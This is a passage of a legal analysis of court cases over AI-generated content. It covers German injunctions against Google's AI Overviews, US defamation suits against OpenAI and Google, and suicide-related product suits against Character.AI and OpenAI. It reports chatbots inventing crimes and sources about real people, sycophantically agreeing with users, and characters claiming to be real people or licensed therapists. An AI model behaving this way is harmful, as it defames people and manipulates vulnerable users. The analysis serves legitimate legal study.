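Germany's constitution gives opinions strong protection, even if they are harsh or unfounded. The court treated the claim that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a value judgement. It then weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' right to their business reputation.

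The judges gave Google's interests little weight for two reasons. The opinion rested mainly on the false connection with the other firms, and under German law an opinion deserves less protection when the facts behind it are untrue. The opinion also came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The judges therefore considered the overviews mainly a business activity, and at most secondarily an attempt to join public debate.

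Liability for an AI overview and its protection as speech are separate questions, though Google could object that the court was inconsistent in treating the overview as Google's statement for liability but hardly as Google's speech for protection. A shopkeeper is responsible for a sign that falls on a customer, even though he didn't mean to express anything by it. Similarly, Google's control over the system can make it responsible for a sentence that expresses nobody's view. Oster and Busch think that AI search engines can claim freedom of expression in principle, but they expect weaker protection the less a text reflects a human decision.

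The judgment gives little attention to readers' interest in hearing about genuine complaints. The court required Google to show the truth of damaging factual claims, such as the accusation that the publishers kept demanding money from people who had paid. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The court found only that Google had not substantiated the claims in fast-track proceedings, not that every unhappy customer was wrong. An operator that wants to avoid this risk may stop summarising criticism of companies. Quoting individual reviews and marking them as quotations would probably be safer, if Oster and Busch are right about quotations.

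### What the court ordered

The court issued an interim injunction, a temporary order that does not finally decide the dispute. It banned eight of the ten statements the publishing house had asked it to ban, and seven of the subsidiary's nine. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain its managing directors for up to six months. The publishers had not asked for damages, and the court awarded none. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%. The order is not limited to Germany.

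Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the texts no longer appeared. As in the Aesthetify case, their disappearance was not enough without a binding promise backed by a penalty, and Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again.

Both publishers lost on two claims. The first sought to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second sought to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection. The court found that neither overview said this and that readers might at most infer it. This looks like a mistake, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

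The injunction protects only these two publishers, and only against statements like the ones in the two overviews. Any other business that Google's system confuses with a scam will have to complain, and possibly sue, on its own behalf.

### The appeal and a contrary ruling from Berlin

Google said in June that it considers the ruling wrong and would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), a Russian news item based on a Reuters report, adds that Google described most overviews as accurate but conceded that some lose context or misinterpret web content. The technology policy database Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *Germany*, listed the injunction as in force in July. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December. German interim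 proceedings cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice, so the Aesthetify appeal will probably be that court's first case on who is answerable for AI-written statements.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view. His examples include the Aesthetify judgment, a Hamburg decision about something a chatbot made up, and a Frankfurt decision from September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

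A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company wanted to stop Google from naming its brands when users asked for imitations of them. Google's overviews and its chat-like AI Mode had answered with lists of imitations and links to sellers. The Berlin judges held that a reasonably attentive user would recognise these answers as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. They also found that Google did not steer the answers, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query. If the Berlin court is right, the Munich court misjudged both what users understand and how much control Google has over the answers.

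Part of the disagreement comes from the law. The perfume company relied on trade mark and competition law, and the main question was whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed. Other websites had compared the perfumes with imitations, but no linked page connected the Munich publishers with the other firms, so the answer about the publishers could not have depended entirely on what third parties had published.

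The courts disagree, however, about control. The Munich judges asked who could change the system, while the Berlin judges asked who determined the particular answer. No person decides each sentence that a language model writes, so under the Berlin approach a false claim that the model invented might have no author. The Munich approach therefore seems better suited to false statements. Neither court cited any research on how people read overviews, so what users understand from them remains an open question.

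Oster and Busch consider AI answers the operator's own content, but they set out another possible defence for Google. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but required Google to check them only after a complaint. Courts could apply the same rule to overviews, since checking each one in advance could make a fast search service impractical. The Munich judges distinguished the earlier case because autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer. That difference explains why an overview can do more damage, but it doesn't make overviews any easier for Google to check in advance.

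Even so, this defence would not have protected Google in Munich, because Google had received complaints and had not checked them. A rule requiring companies to check after any credible complaint, not only after an obvious violation, looks like a reasonable compromise. It would get errors corrected, although victims would probably bear any losses from before they complained. Only the EU's Court of Justice could finally decide whether the protection for hosts should extend to AI answers in this way.

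Keeping AI answers outside the Digital Services Act also has a drawback for victims. The act shields companies, but it also requires hosts, for example, to provide a way to report illegal content. Oster and Busch warn that such duties may not apply to AI answers if the act does not cover them.

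## Defamation suits against OpenAI and Google in the United States

The Munich publishers won an order against Google without proving that anyone at the company was at fault, and they did not ask for money. In the United States, people who sue over a chatbot's claims usually want damages, which are harder to get. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have awarded damages for a defamatory statement that a chatbot made up. The radio host Mark Walters brought the most developed case, against OpenAI, and lost. Google failed to end two other cases early, so it may now have to disclose what its staff knew about the false statements and what they did about them.

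### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. Lawyers call the communication "publication" even if it reached only one person, but an answer that only the plaintiff has read does not qualify as publication.

An obvious joke does not count as defamation. In an analysis, the think tank AEI cites the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim against *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement that showed him preaching drunk. The jury thought no reasonable reader would take it as fact.

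A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it doesn't require spite. The plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of actual malice, which is more than showing that it is probably true.

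The standard works well for newspapers because lawyers can question the reporter and the editor about what they knew. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Yet Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a plaintiff suing a company must still show that particular people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Those people might have known that their system makes false statements in general, or they might have known about the specific false statement. Walters relied on the first kind of knowledge and lost, while the plaintiffs now suing Google rely mostly on the second.

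The stage of a case also matters. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. If the case survives, it enters discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. After that, the judge can grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial, if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Walters got past the first stage but lost at summary judgment.

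### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl sat on its board, and Walters was one of its spokespeople. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl first asked ChatGPT to open a link and describe the suit, which it said it could not do. AEI notes that ChatGPT also warned him that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT then produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation.

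The real complaint contained no such accusation. Riehl established this within about 90 minutes and never published the claim.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County refused in January 2024, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). On 19 May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds.

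The first concerned what the output meant to its reader. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had repeatedly seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and had just learned that ChatGPT could not open the document. Cason concluded that such a reader would not have believed the accusation without checking it, and Riehl had not believed it.

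On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it had been. Walters also had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. Cason also held that Walters, whose show reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute period, was a public figure and had not shown actual malice.

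The last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded under oath that the statement had caused him no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman calls the lawsuit "terrible" and thinks it offers only limited lessons about when developers are liable. That seems right, because the plaintiff's case was very weak. The only reader was unusually well informed and did not believe what he read, and the plaintiff had lost nothing.

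### How much a disclaimer excuses

The ruling is narrow if it depends on what Riehl knew and very broad if it depends on OpenAI's standard disclaimers. Pope and Levine-Patton (2026), in *When ChatGPT Lies*, read it broadly, as finding that the output carried no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly warns users that outputs may be inaccurate. Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough, there is little left to sue over. The narrow reading fits the facts better, because Cason relied on what Riehl had learned from earlier fabrications and on specific warnings in that conversation, as well as on the general notice.

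A general notice also differs from a parody, because someone who recognises a parody thinks the events never happened, while someone who reads that an assistant "can make mistakes" still expects most of its answers to be right. In *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts at Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. He quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. A newspaper that accused a named man of embezzlement could hardly defend itself with a notice that one story in ten was wrong.

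The warnings in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment had a weak effect, which gives this argument some support, though they were about advertising rather than errors.

Another problem with Cason's approach to negligence is that, as Goldman notes, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court will measure it, while smaller developers may struggle to keep up. A future plaintiff with a good expert could propose a different standard, cite Kalai and colleagues on the incentive to guess, and ask why a chatbot that had correctly said it could not open a document went on to summarise it.

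### Robby Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That case had settled by the time he sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

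Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case on 24 July 2026. Her account of the facts comes from the unproven allegations in Starbuck's complaint, which she had to assume were true.

In December 2023, Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked Starbuck to a white supremacist and, when asked, gave arguments for executing him. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. Starbuck complained on X again that month. Two days later, the employee wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

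Starbuck then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Between 14 August and 17 October, Google's AI produced the 22 statements he is suing over. The statements were that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had raped a minor or been accused of it, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the AI also invented sources. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. Some news reports, including Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), describe the suit as being about Bard, but Bard's statements are only background, since all 22 statements he is suing over date from 2025.

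Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question. Delaware also lets a claim survive such a motion if it could possibly succeed, even if it probably won't.

### Who read the statements

Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate and objected that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming".

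Adams did not think he had to name anyone yet. He had described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether there was any truth in the assault allegations Google's AI had reported, and the other believed he had been at the Capitol riot. Delaware law differs significantly from the test in Walters's case because it does not require the recipient to have believed the statement.

Starbuck also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that he himself said constantly lied about him. Adams thought the system might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly, so she inferred that at least some of those users had seen the 22 statements.

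The number is poor evidence, although its precision makes it look reliable. A language model cannot work out how many people have received a particular falsehood. It would have to look the answer up in Google's records, and nobody has shown that it could.

Google's records, if they still exist, should settle the matter better than its chatbot can, because they could show who typed the questions and how leading the questions were. Five of the 22 statements date from a single day, two days after the second letter, which would fit someone testing the system on purpose. If only Starbuck and his own team saw a statement, he may have trouble proving that Google published it to anyone else. Adams left this open and would not assume that Starbuck had manipulated the AI, because at this stage she had to draw any reasonable inference in his favour.

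Even if he did use leading questions, that would not be a complete defense for Google. The output a plaintiff gets while gathering evidence can match what other users see, and Google would still be answerable for what those users read. A plaintiff would therefore do well to collect screenshots from other people who asked ordinary questions.

Google also argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements. The complaint did not mention any disclaimers, so Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, or accept them as fact without ordinary proof. She refused because she could not tell which warning Google had shown to which readers, what it said or how prominent it was. The court in Georgia, by contrast, had known exactly what Riehl saw. Google can raise the argument again after discovery.

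### What Google knew

Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice is probably the two letters. After he had complained twice in writing, the company could less plausibly say it didn't know what its chatbot was telling people about him.

Adams had not seen the letters, since neither side supplied them. She held that they might have identified the false statements, and might have reached people who could have corrected the statements and chose not to. The letters cannot have quoted any of the 22 statements, because the first appeared after the second letter. The letters' value as evidence will therefore depend largely on how closely the 22 statements resemble whatever Starbuck had complained about. A warning that the AI was producing false rape allegations would be strong evidence about later rape allegations, but weaker evidence about an allegation involving a shooting.

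Google replied that telling its lawyers is not the same as telling the engineers responsible for the output. Adams would not rule out that the legal department shared that responsibility, especially as building and managing an AI system is a team effort. That answer is sensible for now, because if notice to the legal department did not count, most victims would have no practical way of giving notice. They cannot know which engineer to write to.

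Google also complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage, but the question will matter later. Aesthetify needed only a new instruction and a word filter to fix its problem, but Google's AI answers questions about everyone, and a filter on a person's name would also block accurate reporting about him. If public figures could get such a filter by threatening to sue, some would use it to hide true stories. Still, after two letters, it seems modest to ask Google to block any answer that accuses a particular person of a sex crime without quoting an identifiable source.

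On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not let courts presume harm. Adams held that emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over the false accusations, and he had received death threats that the FBI was investigating.

### A confession from the chatbot

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If such a bias existed, it would show that people at Google intended to defame him, which is worse than recklessness.

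Adams declined Google's request to infer that leading questions had produced the answer. She thought it possible that the AI had examined its own programming, learned that Google had designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery. Calvert (2026) uses the same word in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* and asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker".

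A language model's statement that Google set out to ruin someone deserves very little weight as evidence. An employee's confession of this would count because the employee witnessed the company's decisions. The model did not, and its training does not give it a record of why its developers made their choices. It could report their motives reliably only if it had access to documents about them, and those documents would be better evidence.

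Sycophancy further weakens the confession as evidence. A user who suspects political bias and repeatedly asks the model about it makes it fairly clear what answer they want. Someone who asked the same model to defend Google might well get a denial, and it would be strange for a company's liability to depend on which user asked.

A plaintiff who wants Google to answer for everything its AI writes could argue that the confession is Google's own statement, but that would not make it true, and Starbuck's whole case is that Google's AI writes false things about him. Adams's decision to keep the theory for now makes sense only because she asked whether it was possible. Discovery could produce emails or training instructions that show actual bias. Without something like that, it is hard to see how the chatbot's words could amount to clear and convincing evidence.

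### James Keene and the life sentence

James Keene has sued Google for defamation. He describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained neither claim.

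Keene's case is in a federal court in Illinois. Google argued that the overviews were not statements of fact, because a disclaimer warned that AI "may include mistakes" and because they were only starting points for research. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let at least part of the claim go ahead. He could not dismiss the case because of the disclaimer, since the parties disputed whether one had appeared at all. According to Keene's new complaint, filed on 14 October, the court dismissed one exhibit from the original complaint. The new complaint omits the allegations tied to that exhibit.

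The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, meaning someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject, so he too must prove actual malice. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". But he alleges that on 15 June 2026 an overview again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina.

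If Keene can prove this, his evidence that Google knew is better than Starbuck's in one respect, because the same falsehood came back after Google had acknowledged it. The apology does not settle the matter. Google's staff may have believed they had fixed the problem, in which case they were mistaken and perhaps careless, but not necessarily reckless. The case could depend on what they did after apologising, including whether they ever checked that the problem was fixed.

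Some of Keene's newer allegations look weaker. Overviews in July and September 2026 called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin, but he did go to prison, and American courts generally excuse inaccuracies that leave the gist of a statement true. He also demands at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint but "$250.000.000", apparently meaning 250 million, in a later paragraph.

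### The solar company that lost customers

Neither Starbuck nor Keene has yet proved that anyone acted on what they read, but Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers did. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that people were cancelling contracts. No government had ever sued the company, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company that Google searches had led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

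Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint describes one cancelled project worth $150,000 and seeks between $110 million and $210 million in total, according to Tech Help Canada's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The gap between those sums suggests that the argument over damages will be about people who read the overview and never called, whom nobody can easily count. A customer who cancelled a contract can testify about why, and that testimony would be strong evidence of reliance. Walters had no comparable evidence. If the court treats Wolf River as a private company, the company may have to prove only negligence.

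So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to a federal court, but a judge there sent it back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that Google could already tell the case was eligible for federal court from a letter in which Wolf River claimed more than $24 million in damages. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google is liable.

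In one post, Volokh counted nine American lawsuits of this kind. He notes that the two most recent of the nine allege that an AI mischaracterised real events rather than inventing them. Those cases may be harder to win because the company can argue about interpretation.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. If someone publishes a lie on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook's owner, Meta. Under the law, nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The law firm Finnegan explains that a platform loses the protection if it materially contributes to the content.

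None of the three arguments Adams considered in Starbuck's case was about Section 230, even though that law can end a case at the outset. Volokh and Bambauer discuss in *Can AI Libel You?* why the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. Walters's case illustrates the basic reason. No website had accused him of embezzlement before ChatGPT did, so OpenAI was not passing on the words of another "provider."

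A company could still reasonably argue for protection. A model learns from other people's writing, and a search summary often repeats the substance of a few linked pages, much as ordinary search results quote them. The user also decides what to ask. A court could therefore see the chatbot as a neutral tool that someone else used to produce a falsehood. The argument is strongest for a faithful summary of a false article and weakest for a crime that appears in none of the sources.

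Two rulings on advertising from 24 March 2026 show how a court might decide whether Section 230 protects a company whose AI tool helped write the content at issue. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one advertisement that appeared to show the businessman Kevin O'Leary promoting a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' prompting, but held that if the allegations were true, the language was "still the creation of Meta". Section 230 therefore did not protect the company at that stage.

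On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. These plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. He regarded the algorithms as neutral tools for distributing other people's content.

Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that the first ruling can be read to mean that the law does not cover new text that a model writes, but may cover text it repeats word for word from a user or a source. On that reading, Google would have had a good defence against Keene if Wikipedia had called him a murderer and the overview had quoted it. Most AI summaries are paraphrases, which fall somewhere between new text and quotation.

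Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the ruling unprecedented among courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. They point out that Seeborg could have denied protection on the narrower ground that Meta had allegedly contributed to the advertisements, without treating them as Meta's own creation. That ground would usually be enough in a defamation case, because a chatbot that adds a false conviction to an otherwise accurate biography has contributed the defamatory part.

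No appeal court has tested this reasoning in the *Bouck* case. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case because federal law bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities bar. Another judge followed Seeborg's ruling in two similar cases in July. A defamation plaintiff like Keene would not face this problem, because what Google wrote about him did not lead anyone to buy shares.

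Seeborg's March ruling also dealt with what a company knows when software does its checking. Meta argued that no human had looked at the scam advertisements, because its review was automated. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance on the basis of that choice. Goldman thinks this reasoning skips the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

The same question could arise over complaints about defamation. Actual malice depends on what responsible people knew, so a company whose software read and answered every complaint could argue that none of its staff had learned of the falsehood. Treating everything the software received as the company's knowledge would be too strict, because the software may receive thousands of unfounded complaints. A court could instead ask whether the people who set up the system made sure that a credible complaint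 would reach someone able to act on it.

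## Character.AI, OpenAI and the suits over harm to users

Most of the families who have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over suicides and delusions argue that the companies sold a dangerously designed product. They take this approach because a defamation claim requires a false statement about the person suing, and they often have none. They complain instead of months of affectionate or agreeable replies, many neither true nor false. No American court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a user's death, so most of what follows about the victims comes from the plaintiffs' allegations.

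### The death of Sewell Setzer

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual.

According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024, his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with one of the characters and died by suicide. The character's last reply was affectionate and did not mention suicide.

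Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). Like Adams in Starbuck's case, Conway had to assume the allegations were true.

### Suing over a design

Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The defect can be a dangerous design or a missing warning.

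A product liability claim does not depend on whether a machine's words count as the company's own, the question that occupied the courts in Hamm and Munich. The company has to answer because it put the product on the market, as a manufacturer does when its water heater explodes.

Product liability is difficult to apply to chatbots because it developed around physical objects. Florida follows a legal text whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas or words as products. Conway's examples include a failed suit by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, said the app had distracted the driver, so the complaint was about how the app worked and not about any idea in it.

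Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's claims, holding that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations may have done the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of these alleged defects.

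The line is hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check could keep a 14-year-old out without changing what the characters write, but human mannerisms consist largely of words. According to the complaint, the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted that they were real people. Much of designing a language model is shaping what it will write, so a jury could not easily separate how a character talked from what it said, and Conway did not explain how a jury should do so.

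Garcia alleges in her complaint that Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people assume that whoever produces language is accountable for it. She argues that Sewell did this with characters that were accountable to nobody. On this theory, the product was defective because it imitated a responsible speaker.

### Duty, warnings and Google's part

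Garcia also claimed negligence, which required her to show that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not normally make anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Conway found no authority for extending this rule to an app. But she held that a company that releases a product with a foreseeable risk it can control has a duty to take precautions.

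On the missing warnings, Character Technologies' founders argued that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring her to show either. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Such an allegation makes causation somewhat easier to examine, because a parent can testify to a jury about what she would have done with a warning.

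Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices survived because she alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. She also complained about characters that posed as licensed therapists, but she never specifically alleged that he believed they were licensed. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact.

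Google remained a defendant although it had not released the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google supplied computing power the app needed to run, and that Google's own research had shown the dangers. Conway thought this could make Google liable both as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping Character Technologies. A supplier could therefore be answerable for an app when, like Google's alleged role, its involvement goes beyond selling standard computing services.

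According to the complaint, Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by Shazeer and De Freitas in 2021, citing its safety policies. That refusal became evidence of what Google knew about the dangers. If safety research alone made a company liable, companies would do less of it. But Garcia makes a stronger allegation, that Google knew of the dangers and then supported the product anyway.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

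The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts apply it to damages awards as well as censorship. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role-Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* describes a "mountain" of precedent in which courts dismissed suits over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Character Technologies also asked for dismissal.

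Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, and noted that the chatbot has none of its own because it is not a person. But she left open whether the output was speech, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage.

She thought the company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain view carries out a human choice, and so expresses it. But if a company tells an AI to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice about a particular post.

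Calvert disagreed with Conway a month later in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026), he explains that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence.

Some defenders of free-speech protection for chatbot output look for a human speaker behind the model. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, and that the model's output conveys their expression. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the digital rights groups CDT and EFF also argues that an appeal court should take up the case immediately.

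Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent families in these suits, replies that the output lacks the human intention that expression requires. But a text can inform or move its reader even if nobody meant it. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026), a survey of the scholarship, reports a view that helps Calvert more than it helps Garcia. On this view, the first question in American law is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker.

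The argument from readers' rights seems better than FIRE's argument from developers' choices. FIRE's argument would also be awkward for companies in other lawsuits, because if everything a model writes transmits its developer's expression, the developer can hardly tell someone like Starbuck that it never said anything about him. Protecting that expression would not make the developer immune in a case like his, since newspaper articles are also protected speech and newspapers still pay for libel.

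Garcia also had an answer that did not depend on whether the output was speech. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that age checks and filters for obscene material would not alter any speech the company was entitled to offer. She added that even if the output was speech, the court should apply only intermediate scrutiny, a test that lets the government restrict speech more easily than strict scrutiny does.

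This works well for age checks but much less well for sycophancy, which is central to the suits against OpenAI. A court that required OpenAI to make ChatGPT agree less with its users would be changing what ChatGPT writes to adults, and would probably have to decide whether that writing is protected speech.

### A settlement that decided nothing

In January 2026, before any appeal court had ruled on Garcia's case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including hers. Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations were good enough for the case to continue, and other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to. Calvert lists questions that remain open, including whether chatbots are products or services, how to prove causation and whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' output.

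Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. In Kun's terms, a settlement may serve as a sanction, but it also ends the process that could have brought Google's internal research into open court.

### Adam Raine and the suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and "actively worked to displace" his connections with his family. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Calvert, the company points to problems Adam already had, and says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

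Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In a petition to have the cases handled together, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT harmed users by storing intimate details in its memory, writing as though it felt empathy, affirming whatever emotions they expressed, and keeping the conversation going. They say it could also take the place of other people because it was available at any hour, and they call the result "harmful psychological dependency".

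Findings by Jain and colleagues on memory and by Cheng and colleagues on flattery support parts of this account. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Those who used a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

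None of this shows what happens to someone in a crisis. The petition's further claim that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" goes well beyond these experiments. Calvert notes that "AI psychosis" is not an officially recognised disorder.

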